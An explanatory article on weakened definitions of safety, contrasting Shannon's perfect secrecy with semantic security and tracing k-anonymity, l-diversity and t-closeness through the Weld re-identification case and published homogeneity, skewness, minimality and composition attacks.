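# Weakened safety definitions that could be met but did not protect: k-anonymity, obfuscation, robustness scores and AI alignment

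## What a definition of safety promises, and when a weaker one stops protecting

In cryptography, data privacy and machine learning, a definition of safety states precisely what a system must do to be called safe. Engineers build to the definition, reviewers check systems against it, and lawmakers sometimes write it into law. Often no useful system can satisfy the strongest definition, or satisfying it is impractical, so researchers adopt a weaker one that working systems can meet. This is common and often wise, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on a weakened definition. In some cases, though, systems fully met the weaker definition and the harm it was written to prevent happened anyway. A well-known example is k-anonymity, a rule for publishing personal records that requires each record to share its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others.

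### The three parts of a definition

A protective definition specifies what it protects, what the attacker knows and can do, and what counts as failure. Encryption, for example, protects a message. The attacker taps the line and knows which method the two parties use, but lacks their secret key. Failure means that the attacker learns something about the message. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the general form, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

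A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. It may limit the attacker's abilities, for instance by assuming they can read traffic but not alter it. But it should not assume anything about the attacker's strategy. Katz and Lindell insist on this because nobody can foresee every way to use a given ability, and past attempts have failed.

Beginners tend to define failure too narrowly, even when they have chosen the right object to protect and a reasonable attacker. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the answers tend to come in the same order. Students first propose that no attacker can find the key. A cipher that ignores its key and prints the message unchanged meets that definition. They next propose that no attacker can recover the whole message, but a cipher could meet that definition while revealing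 90 percent of the text. An employment contract is mostly standard text, so the revealed part may well include the salary. The third proposal is that no attacker can determine any single character, but the ciphertext might still show whether the salary is above or below $100,000. Cryptographers today require that no attacker can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext.

### A weakening that held: from perfect secrecy to semantic security

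In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy, the strongest possible standard for encryption, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. It requires that intercepting a ciphertext not change the enemy's beliefs about the message. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E. Shannon allowed the enemy unlimited time and full knowledge of the system, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe".

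The one-time pad meets this standard. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, draws a random key of the same length, and flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. For any ciphertext and any message of that length, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext, so the ciphertext gives no evidence for one message over another.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there are fewer keys than messages, decrypting a ciphertext under every key will leave out at least one message, so seeing the ciphertext lets an enemy rule that message out. Two offices that want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore first share a gigabyte of key by some safe route, and they can never use that key again. With a short key, an enemy with unlimited time usually needs only a little ciphertext to recover the message.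 Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of English are enough to leave one plausible solution for a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another.

Shannon also discussed "practical secrecy", meaning how much work it takes to break a cipher, but for decades cryptographers had no agreed definition to build on. They devised a scheme, waited for attacks and revised it, as Phillip Rogaway (2012) recounts in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) changed that by defining semantic security, which requires that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could also compute without it.

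They defined this precisely with guessing games. Suppose that 70 percent of a firm's staff earn less than $100,000, and an attacker must guess whether a randomly chosen employee does. Without the ciphertext, the attacker does best by always guessing "yes", which is right 70 percent of the time. Semantic security requires that no feasible attacker who also sees the encrypted salary can beat 70 percent by more than a negligible margin, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of the key length. The same must hold for every other question about the message and for every distribution of messages. An attacker is "feasible" if its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

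Goldwasser and Micali then built a scheme that meets the definition, assuming that one problem in number theory is hard. The receiver multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, and publishes n. Nobody knows a fast way to tell, without the primes, whether certain numbers are squares modulo n, meaning remainders left when a perfect square is divided by n. The receiver also publishes y, a non-square that easy tests do not distinguish from a square. The sender picks a new random x for each bit and transmits x² mod n for a 0 or yx² mod n for a 1. The receiver uses the primes to check quickly whether the transmitted number is a square. Because x is random, the same message looks different each time, so an attacker gains nothing by encrypting a guess and comparing the results.

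The proof shows that any successful eavesdropper could be used to solve the number problem. Suppose an eavesdropper can tell encryptions of two messages apart. If we change the first message into the second, one bit at a time, the frequency with which the eavesdropper answers "first" must jump at some step. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit, so the eavesdropper's answers there reveal whether one particular number is a square. If that problem is hard, no such eavesdropper exists.

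Semantic security differs from perfect secrecy only in assuming that the attacker has limited computing time, where Shannon allowed an unlimited amount. Both definitions protect the message and count it as a failure if the attacker learns anything about it. The time limit is a mild concession, since every real attacker has one, and it removes the need for a key as long as the message.

The definition covers only attackers who passively intercept messages, and later cryptographers wrote stronger versions for attackers who can also submit their own ciphertexts and see how they decrypt. Every practical scheme also relies on an unproved assumption that could turn out to be false. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect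 the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards body NIST, which rest on different mathematics. If an encryption scheme's assumption turns out to be false, the scheme no longer satisfies semantic security and should be replaced, but this gives no reason to think that the definition protects less than it seemed to.

### The test for a hollow definition

The test starts from the original concern, which is the harm a definition was written to prevent, stated without reference to the definition. For encryption, it might be "an eavesdropper learns something about what I wrote". A weaker definition is hollow if builders can meet it but the harm still occurs in a realistic system that meets it.

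The condition that builders can meet W matters because people can see when an impossible definition fails. The statistician Tore Dalenius wanted published statistics to reveal nothing new about any individual, and cryptographers once hoped for scrambled programs that reveal nothing beyond their outputs. Proofs later showed that neither goal is achievable in general, so no working product can rely on either. A definition that can be met but doesn't protect does more damage, because real products meet it and people then trust them.

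The word "realistic" excludes contrived examples, such as the cipher that prints its message unchanged. That cipher exposes a hole in the definition "no attacker can find the key", which a careful author would fix, but it harms no one because nobody would sell it. The letter-swapping cipher is a realistic example because people did use ciphers of that kind. Newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles, even though there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* estimates that trying them all would take much longer than a lifetime. But each letter always maps to the same substitute, and e makes up about 12.7 percent of English text, so the most common symbol in the ciphertext probably stands for e. A large number of keys is necessary for security but not sufficient, so it fails as a definition of security.

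In the years just before semantic security, designers built encryption from functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and their goal was that nobody could recover the message. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman used such encryption in a protocol for playing poker over the telephone. Goldwasser and Micali report that Richard Lipton then noticed that an opponent could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden. The encryption raises each card's number to a secret odd power modulo a prime, which leaves squares as squares and non-squares as non-squares. An opponent could therefore sort the hidden cards into two groups without decrypting any of them. The encryption still met the designers' goal, because recovering a whole card remained as hard as ever, but it didn't protect poker players, who need to keep opponents from learning anything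 about their hands.

The same definition can give too little protection in one use and enough in another. "Nobody can recover the whole message" would be enough for a random serial number that is worthless unless complete. A flaw in a definition is also no reason to condemn the people who wrote it. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), Rogaway describes a definition that he and Mihir Bellare wrote for protocols that give two parties a shared secret key. It required the attacker to stop probing the system after the final challenge. Charles Rackoff soon found an example in which a key that met the definition could still leave an application insecure, and dropping the restriction fixed the problem. Rogaway thinks first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor choices or errors. It matters more how quickly people find them, and whether anyone already depends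 on the definition by then.

### Three failures that look similar

Protection can also fail when a sound definition is implemented badly. The one-time pad has perfect secrecy only if each key encrypts one message. If a key is reused, anyone who combines the two ciphertexts cancels out the key and is left with the two messages combined, which is often enough to work out both. A pad used twice therefore does not meet the definition. The textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* gives the historical example of the VENONA project, in which codebreakers read Soviet messages because key material had been issued twice. Software can also implement a sound algorithm wrongly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes bugs of this kind, which its model had found in cryptographic libraries, from the mathematical flaws that the model later found in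 algorithms themselves.

Smart cards are harder to classify. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with valid security proofs that leaked their keys once engineers put them on cards, because an attacker could measure changes in the card's power use during encryption. It makes more sense to call this a failure of implementation than a failure of the definition, although the definition did leave out an attacker with a power meter. The definition covers a scheme that gives the attacker a ciphertext, but the card also gave out a power trace. The same scheme remains secure on a machine whose power use nobody can monitor.

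Overstatement is a different fault, in which the definition is sound and the system meets it, but someone claims it guarantees more than it does. Semantic security against a passive eavesdropper limits what the eavesdropper can learn from an encrypted message, but it doesn't guarantee that the message arrives unaltered. In Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme, anyone who can intercept an encrypted bit can flip it by multiplying the transmitted number by the public value y, without learning what the bit was. A salesman who told a bank that this encryption protects its payment orders from tampering would be overstating what it guarantees.

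The last of the three is gaming, where people raise a score by exploiting the way it is measured. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. For example, a school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils on past papers without teaching them much. A definition can be hollow without such pressure, as with the poker protocol, which leaked although nobody had tuned it to pass a test.

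Hollowness and overstatement are the easiest pair to confuse, and defenders of a failed definition have a motive to confuse them. They can always reply that the definition never covered the harm that occurred and that users expected too much. Sometimes they are right. The original proposal can settle the question, because it shows which harm the definition was meant to prevent. The definition was hollow if that is the harm that occurred. If the proposal excluded that harm, whoever later promised protection against it overstated the guarantee.

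The cases that follow include all four failures. Each case is labeled as a hollow definition, bad implementation, overstatement or gaming, and some have more than one label because a hollow definition is also easy to oversell.

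## k-anonymity, 1997 to 2002

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers a copy of its patient records and sold another copy to industry. The records covered about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit. The commission had removed the names and believed the data were anonymous. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student in computer science at MIT, showed that patients could still be identified, and her work led to k-anonymity.

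### The governor's records

The insurance records still gave each patient's ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same details for 54,805 voters, plus their names and addresses. Anyone with both files could match them on the shared fields and attach names to diagnoses. Identifying people in a dataset by matching its records to another source is called a linkage attack. William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, lived in Cambridge and was in the insurance data. Sweeney reports in *k-Anonymity* (2002) that six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code.

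Weld was not an unusual case. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) reported that 12 percent of people on the Cambridge voter list had a unique birth date. Birth date and five-digit ZIP code together were unique for 69 percent, and birth date and nine-digit ZIP code for 97 percent. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex were likely to be unique for 87 percent of Americans.

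That estimate is probably too high. There are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations of sex and birth date for people aged 19 to 24. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as likely unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But if 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40 percent of them have a combination to themselves. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) calculated the expected share of unique people as 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000, which is still far too high to call such data anonymous. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain why the two estimates differ, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference. *How unique am I?*, a later page from Sweeney's lab, gives Sweeney's figure as "at most 87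 percent".

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objected that the voter list could not prove the match. The list left out almost half of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, and one of those missing might have been a man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones estimated the chance of a correct match at 62 to 66 percent, based on the 150 to 175 men of Weld's age in that ZIP code. He thinks news reports confirmed the match, because anyone could compare their details with the medical record. Weld had collapsed at a college graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza.

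Barth-Jones is right that an incomplete voter list can't prove a match, but his figure for the chance of a correct match looks too low. It treats every man of Weld's age as someone who might share his birthday, but the list had already ruled out the registered men. By Barth-Jones's count, about 35 percent of voting-age residents were missing from the list. If the same was true of men of Weld's age, the chance that none of the missing men shared his birthday was about 85 percent. Even a man who did share it could have been mistaken for Weld only if he was also in the insurance data.

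The writer Andy Oram put the criticism to Sweeney in *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* (2012). She replied that she hadn't needed to know anything about Weld's medical history, because the combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code is unique for most Americans. That makes a match likely to be correct, but it doesn't confirm any particular match. Sweeney had conceded in *Guaranteeing Anonymity when Sharing Medical Data* (1997) that local population lists are often inaccurate in college towns, and Cambridge is one. Khaled El Emam, who runs a company that anonymizes health data, told Oram that nobody had fully documented the Weld attack.

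A later experiment gives better evidence because the researchers could check the names they found. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that Sweeney's team examined volunteers' profiles in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data. About 579 profiles gave birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the team matched 241 of them to names using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed 97 percent of those names, allowing for nicknames; *How unique am I?* gives a range of 84 to 97 percent.

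### Counting matching rows

As a defense, Sweeney proposed making each released record fit several people. She described the idea in 1997 in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*. A year later, she and Pierangela Samarati, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, defined it formally. The definition uses a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes such as ZIP code, birth date and sex that can identify a person in combination. A table satisfies k-anonymity for a quasi-identifier if every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in the table appears in at least k rows. With k = 5, everyone in the release has the same quasi-identifier values as at least four others.

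Data holders reach the required k through generalization and suppression. Generalization replaces a value with a vaguer one that is still true, such as a birth date with a birth year. Suppression withholds a value or a whole row. The twelve patients below come from Sweeney's 2000 paper, and the last two columns match the 2-anonymous table she published in 2002.

| Race | Sex | Birth date | ZIP | Diagnosis | Released birth | Released ZIP |
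|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | m | 9/20/65 | 02141 | short of breath | 1965 | 0214* |
| Black | m | 2/14/65 | 02141 | chest pain | 1965 | 0214* |
| Black | f | 10/23/65 | 02138 | hypertension | 1965 | 0213* |
| Black | f | 8/24/65 | 02138 | hypertension | 1965 | 0213* |
| Black | f | 11/7/64 | 02138 | obesity | 1964 | 0213* |
| Black | f | 12/1/64 | 02138 | chest pain | 1964 | 0213* |
| White | m | 10/23/64 | 02138 | chest pain | 1964 | 0213* |
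| White | f | 3/15/65 | 02139 | hypertension | row removed | row removed |
| White | m | 8/13/64 | 02139 | obesity | 1964 | 0213* |
| White | m | 5/5/64 | 02139 | short of breath | 1964 | 0213* |
| White | m | 2/13/67 | 02138 | chest pain | 1967 | 0213* |
| White | m | 3/21/67 | 02138 | chest pain | 1967 | 0213* |

The quasi-identifier here is race, sex, birth date and ZIP code. At first every patient is unique. Cutting birth dates to the year puts ten patients into pairs, but a white man born in 1964 and a white woman born in 1965 are still unique. Dropping the last digit of the ZIP code puts the man in a group with two others. The holder removes the woman's row because she is the only white woman in the table. The remaining eleven rows form five groups of two or three.

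The holder could have kept her row by replacing "white" and "black" with "person" for her and for the two black women born in 1965. Even a small table offers many such choices, and finding the best one is hard. Meyerson and Williams (2004), in *On the Complexity of Optimal K-Anonymity*, proved that withholding as few entries as possible is NP-hard when k is 3 or more, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. They also gave an approximate method, but for k = 5 it guarantees only that the number of entries withheld is at most about 50 times the number necessary.

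Practical programs do well enough without a guarantee. Sweeney's program Datafly repeatedly generalizes the field with the most distinct values until at most k rows remain outside a large enough group, then deletes those rows. On the table above, it would shorten the birth dates and then delete two patients. In *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression*, Sweeney (2002) showed that Datafly always satisfies the definition but can blur the data more than necessary. She also found that µ-Argus, a program from Statistics Netherlands, checked combinations of only two or three fields, so it could release a row that was unique on four. This was a flaw in the implementation, since the output did not meet the definition. Later, *Data Privacy Through Optimal k-Anonymization* presented an algorithm that found optimal solutions for real census data. Samarati and Sweeney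 had already tried their own method on the records of 265 patients, with k between 3 and 30, and judged the loss of detail "not severe".

Data holders liked k-anonymity, and regulators later took an interest in it, partly because it is easy to check. A hospital can count the rows in a file without knowing anything about who will attack it. The release also keeps one row per person, and each row is true, if vague. Older statistical methods, such as adding noise or swapping values between people, preserve averages but make individual rows false, and Sweeney wanted rows that fraud investigators or researchers into treatment outcomes could rely on. The parameter k is also simple to explain, but it is hard to choose. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis by Damien Desfontaines, points out that it is difficult to say how much more protection a larger k gives.

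### What the definition gave up

Sweeney acknowledges in the 2002 paper that k-anonymity is a much weaker requirement than full anonymity. She writes that eliminating every inference about people's identities is "typically impossible to guarantee", because a data holder can't consider every possible attack in advance. Her method therefore "seeks to primarily protect against known attacks". Semantic security does not specify the attacker's strategy, but k-anonymity protects against only one, matching released rows to an outside list on a fixed set of fields.

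Sweeney had earlier proposed k-map, which requires each released record to match at least k people in the outside population. This is closer than k-anonymity to what a patient cares about. But to check it, a hospital would have to compare its release with every voter list and customer file that a recipient might hold, which Samarati and Sweeney call "obviously an impossible task". k-anonymity instead counts matching rows in the release. Everyone in the release is also part of the outside population, so if k rows share the same values, at least k people in that population do too.

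On its own, this change makes the rule stricter. Suppose fifty men in a town share a birth year and ZIP code, and only one of them is in the hospital's file. His record satisfies k-map with k = 50 but fails even 2-anonymity. The weakness is that the argument assumes the quasi-identifier includes every field an outsider could match on.

Sweeney states this assumption and says that data holders can probably identify those fields easily. Her earlier work casts doubt on this. In 1998 she had written that anonymity is "in the eye of the beholder", since the risk depends on what the recipient already has. The same year, she and Samarati warned that private and semi-public sources, such as pharmacy records and membership lists, were far too numerous for anyone to foresee every link. Both the 1998 and the 2002 paper leave this risk to laws, policies and contracts, and assume that the holder has chosen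 correctly. Holders can't avoid the problem by putting every field into the quasi-identifier, because they would then have to blur the diagnoses and treatments that researchers want.

Weld's own case shows how k-anonymity can fail when this assumption is wrong. If the commission had made its file k-anonymous for race, sex, birth date and ZIP code, the visit dates, procedures and diagnoses would have stayed exact, because voter lists don't contain them. Anyone who had followed the news could have looked for a man admitted on 18 May 1996 and diagnosed with influenza, and would probably have found the governor. The publicity, which Barth-Jones cites as a reason to doubt the voter-list match, is an equally good reason to doubt a definition designed around voter lists.

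### The attacks Sweeney listed, and one she left out

Sweeney writes that a k-anonymous release can be vulnerable even with the right quasi-identifier, and she describes three attacks. Unsorted matching is possible when a data holder publishes two versions of the same table with people listed in the same order, one with exact ZIP codes but no race and the other with exact race but shortened ZIP codes. A reader can line up the rows and recover both exact values. Shuffling the rows prevents this.

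Shuffling doesn't stop the complementary release attack, which joins two tables on a field outside the quasi-identifier. In Sweeney's example, one table lists a white man born in 1964, with ZIP code 0213*, who is short of breath. The other lists a white man born in the 1960s, with ZIP code 02138, who has the same complaint. No other white patient has it, so both rows must describe the same man. Together they give his birth year and full ZIP code, a combination no other white man in the data has, so the joined data is not 2-anonymous even though each table was. The temporal attack works the same way when a hospital adds patients and publishes an updated table.

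For both of these attacks, Sweeney recommends that later releases either build on the first one or treat every field in it as part of the quasi-identifier. This can work if one office controls and tracks all the releases. But composition, meaning what happens to a guarantee when several releases are combined, is harder to control when the releases come from different organizations, and Sweeney notes that data holders usually act independently. She mentions that the US Departments of Defense and Energy declassified information about joint projects differently, so a reader with both partial releases could reconstruct the original. Neither department could have prevented this by managing only its own releases.

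Sweeney's list leaves out a simpler leak that appears in her own example of a 2-anonymous table. Both black women born in 1965 have hypertension, and both white men born in 1967 have chest pain. If you know that a colleague is in the file, and that she is a black woman born in 1965 who lives in the 0213* area, you can tell that she has hypertension without knowing which row is hers. This leak exposes four of the table's eleven patients, even with a correct quasi-identifier and only one release.

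Samarati had already noted in a footnote to her 2001 paper, *Protecting Respondents' Identities in Microdata Release*, that if all k matching rows have the same health problem, that problem is "inevitably disclosed". She did not change the definition to prevent this.

The 2002 paper sets out to protect identities "or other sensitive properties found in the data", and it counts any unintended release of inferable information about a person as a disclosure. Its abstract is narrower and promises only that nobody can re-identify the people in the data. That fits *Research Accomplishments of Latanya Sweeney, Ph.D*, a 2009 summary, which says that k-anonymity was originally intended to thwart linking and that others later viewed the definition more broadly. On that reading, anyone who expected more than protection from linkage would be overstating the definition. But the Weld linkage mattered because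 it let a stranger read a patient's diagnoses, and a reader of the 2-anonymous table can learn diagnoses too. "Hollow" is therefore the better label, although a table of eleven patients can't show how often real releases leak in this way. Other researchers later named the leak the homogeneity attack and proposed a stricter rule, l-diversity, which requires varied diagnoses within each group.

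## Attacks on k-anonymity and the attempts to repair it, 2005 to 2009

After 2002, researchers found ways to learn private facts from k-anonymous tables and proposed stricter rules, which other researchers soon attacked too. Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, write that dozens of new methods and definitions followed k-anonymity. The best known are l-diversity and t-closeness.

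### Requiring varied diagnoses

*ℓ-diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of an invented hospital with twelve patients, eight of whom appear below. The hospital withholds nationality and publishes each diagnosis with a less precise ZIP code and age.

| ZIP | Age | Nationality | Diagnosis | 4-anonymous release | 3-diverse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13053 | 28 | Russian | heart disease | 130**, under 30 | 1305*, up to 40 |
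| 13068 | 29 | American | heart disease | 130**, under 30 | 1306*, up to 40 |
| 13068 | 21 | Japanese | viral infection | 130**, under 30 | 1306*, up to 40 |
| 13053 | 23 | American | viral infection | 130**, under 30 | 1305*, up to 40 |
| 13053 | 31 | American | cancer | 130**, 30 to 39 | 1305*, up to 40 |
| 13053 | 37 | Indian | cancer | 130**, 30 to 39 | 1305*, up to 40 |
| 13068 | 36 | Japanese | cancer | 130**, 30 to 39 | 1306*, up to 40 |
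| 13068 | 35 | American | cancer | 130**, 30 to 39 | 1306*, up to 40 |

Alice saw an ambulance take away her neighbor Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. In the 4-anonymous release, all four patients in their thirties have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob has cancer. This is the homogeneity attack, and Sweeney's 2-anonymous example was open to it too. Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate how often this would happen by chance in a file of 60,000 people with three equally common diagnoses, divided into groups of five. The other four members of a group all match the first with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so about 148 of the 12,000 groups would have a single diagnosis, exposing about 740 people. Real anonymization programs tend to form fewer and larger groups, which lowers the number, but some diagnoses are much more common than others, which raises it.

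Alice also has a pen-friend, Umeko, who is 21, Japanese and a patient at the same hospital. Umeko's group contains two cases of heart disease and two viral infections. Heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so Alice concludes that Umeko has a viral infection. In a background-knowledge attack like this one, the attacker uses outside facts to rule out some of the diagnoses in a group.

Under l-diversity, every group must contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, here the diagnosis. One version measures this by entropy. If p is the share of a group with a given diagnosis, the sum of −p log p over all diagnoses must be at least log l. A group split evenly among l diagnoses just meets this requirement. In the 3-diverse release, both groups shown above have two cancers, one heart disease and one viral infection. This split is slightly uneven, so the table is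 only 2.8-diverse by the entropy measure. To be certain of a patient's diagnosis, an attacker must rule out every other diagnosis in the group, which takes at least l−1 separate facts. A hospital can therefore raise l to guard against better-informed attackers without knowing which facts they have.

l-diversity was itself a weakening. Its designers began with an ideal they call Bayes-optimal privacy, which compares what an attacker believes about Bob before and after seeing the table and requires the difference to be small. They gave it up because a hospital knows neither the true distribution of diseases in the population nor what each attacker knows. Bob's son might simply tell Alice that Bob doesn't have diabetes. They also concede that no useful release can resist unlimited background knowledge. So they replaced a limit on changes in belief with a requirement on the mix of diagnoses in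 each group, and a group can have a good mix and still change an attacker's beliefs a great deal.

### Comparing each group with the whole table

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) describes a file of 10,000 virus tests, 1 percent of them positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results passes every version of 2-diversity. But anyone who knows that Bob is in that group can now put his chance of being positive at 50 percent, up from 1 percent. The paper calls this the skewness attack. A group of 49 positives and one negative also has the same entropy as a group of one positive and 49 negatives, although a member's chance of being positive is 98 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second.

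For the same file, l-diversity is also stricter than necessary. A group containing only negative results would reveal nothing embarrassing, but it fails 2-diversity. Every group needs at least one of the 100 positive results, so the hospital can form at most 100 groups and must blur the data heavily.

The similarity attack exploits values that differ but mean similar things. Li and colleagues illustrate it with nine patients whose salaries and diseases are both sensitive. The table below shows two ways to group the patients. The last column gives the distance, from 0 to 1, between each group's salaries and those of all nine patients.

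| Release | Group | Salaries | Diseases | Salary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-diverse | 476**, twenties | 3K, 4K, 5K | gastric ulcer, gastritis, stomach cancer | 0.375 |
| 3-diverse | 4790*, 40 and over | 6K, 8K, 11K | gastritis, bronchitis, flu | 0.167 |
| 3-diverse | 476**, thirties | 7K, 9K, 10K | bronchitis, pneumonia, stomach cancer | 0.236 |
| t-close | 4767*, up to 40 | 3K, 5K, 9K | gastric ulcer, stomach cancer, pneumonia | 0.167 |
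| t-close | 4790*, 40 and over | 6K, 8K, 11K | gastritis, bronchitis, flu | 0.167 |
| t-close | 4760*, up to 40 | 4K, 7K, 10K | gastritis, bronchitis, stomach cancer | 0.083 |

The 3-diverse group of patients in their twenties has three different salaries and three different diseases, as the rule requires, but the salaries are all low and the diseases all affect the stomach. Anyone who knows that Bob is in the group therefore learns that he has a low salary and a stomach complaint. Li and colleagues found the same problem in census records of 30,162 people. They treated occupation as sensitive and sorted the 14 occupations into three families of similar jobs. Of the 21 least-blurred tables that met entropy 2-diversity, 13 had a group whose members all worked in the same family of jobs. One table exposed 916 people, though it revealed only the type of job they did.

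Their repair, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, which treats the distributions as piles of earth and measures the work needed to reshape one into the other. Moving all the earth from the lowest salary to the highest gives a distance of 1. The group earning 3K to 5K is 0.375 away from the whole table, so it fails for any t below that. The t-close release mixes low and high salaries in the first group and keeps every group within 0.167 of the whole table.

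t-closeness makes no attempt to hide the overall distribution. If the table reveals that a disease is more common than people thought, that is what the table is for, and the rule limits only what a reader learns by knowing which group Bob is in. The cost is that researchers often want exactly this information, such as how a disease varies with age or place. Li and colleagues accept that loss, because a clear picture of the relationship is also what exposes individuals.

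They also point out that the distance treats a rise from 1 to 11 percent the same as a rise from 40 to 50 percent, although the first is an elevenfold increase. At t = 0.2, one of the two thresholds they tested, a group in the virus file could be 21 percent positive and still pass.

### Learning from what the program did

Anonymization programs are designed to blur data no more than the rule requires, because blurring makes the data less useful. Wong, Fu and colleagues show in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* that an attacker can exploit this minimal blurring. In their example, a simplified 2-diversity rule requires that no more than half the members of any group have HIV.

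| Patient | Birth month | HIV | Published birth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | November 1930 | yes | Nov/Dec 1930 |
| Kim | November 1930 | yes | Nov/Dec 1930 |
| Jeremy, Victoria, Ellen, Sally, Ben | December 1930 | no | Nov/Dec 1930 |

The two November patients break the rule, so the program merges them with the five December patients. The published table shows one group of seven people, two of them with HIV, so each person seems to have a 2 in 7 chance of having it. But suppose an attacker knows who is in the file and when they were born, perhaps from a voter list. Because the program blurred the birth months, the attacker can infer that one of the two original groups broke the rule. The five December patients could not have broken it, since there are only two HIV cases. The November pair must have, and they break the rule only if both have HIV, so the attacker learns that both do.

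More blurring doesn't help. If the hospital published only the year 1930, the attacker could reason in exactly the same way.

Wong and colleagues say that the attack also works on t-closeness. They are right, but their example doesn't show it, because the published table fits equally well with both members of the smaller group having HIV and with neither having it. A different example does. Suppose two of ten patients have HIV, the groups have two and eight members, and t is 0.3. The larger group's HIV rate is always within 0.3 of the overall rate of 0.2, and the pair's rate is outside that range only if both have HIV. If the program merges the groups, it therefore reveals that both members of the pair have HIV.

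They also tested the attack on 45,222 census records, with schooling below the ninth grade as the secret. One small group was three 80-year-olds who were married but living apart from their spouses. One was self-employed and had left school in seventh or eighth grade, and the other two worked for private employers and had finished high school. The program blurred the self-employed person's type of work, and an attacker could infer that it did so to hide that person's schooling. With the limit set at one half, the attacker's confidence about the people exposed averaged about 90 percent. The computation took about three minutes on a 2007 computer. The attacker needs a lot of information, including the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the file and the rule the program followed.

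Wong and colleagues proposed a repair called m-confidentiality, under which an attacker who knows the rule and how the program applies it cannot link anyone to a sensitive value with probability above 1/m. Their program first forms groups without using the sensitive values. If a group has too many sensitive values, the program alters some of them, choosing the new proportion at random from groups that passed. This makes some rows false, which Sweeney had designed k-anonymity to avoid. m-confidentiality came closer than the earlier repairs to the real problem because it took the program into account, but only for one specified kind of attacker. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, defeated it with downcoding, another attack based on minimal blurring.

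### Two hospitals and one patient

A table that reveals little on its own may reveal a diagnosis when someone compares it with another table. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe Alice, a 28-year-old who lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited two hospitals in the same city. One hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous table. Her employer knows her age and address and uses them to find her group in each table.

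| First hospital: 130**, under 30 | Second hospital: 130**, under 35 |
|---|---|
| AIDS | AIDS |
| heart disease | tuberculosis |
| viral infection | tuberculosis |
| viral infection | flu |
| | cancer |
| | cancer |

If Alice went to both hospitals for the same illness, her diagnosis must be in both lists, and AIDS is the only diagnosis that is. Neither hospital made a mistake, and neither list reveals her diagnosis by itself. Both groups would also pass 2-diversity, since one has three different diagnoses and the other has four. Sweeney's complementary release attack matched rows in two versions of the same data. Here the employer never finds out which row is Alice's, and the two hospitals need not know of each other's releases.

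Ganta and colleagues tested this composition attack on two census databases, treating occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two random subsets that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymized the subsets separately with k = 5. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in the first database and about 60 percent in the second. The first database listed only 14 occupations, compared with 247 in the second, so a person's two groups were more likely to have several occupations in common. The attack narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for more than 60 percent of people in the first database and about 95 percent in the second.

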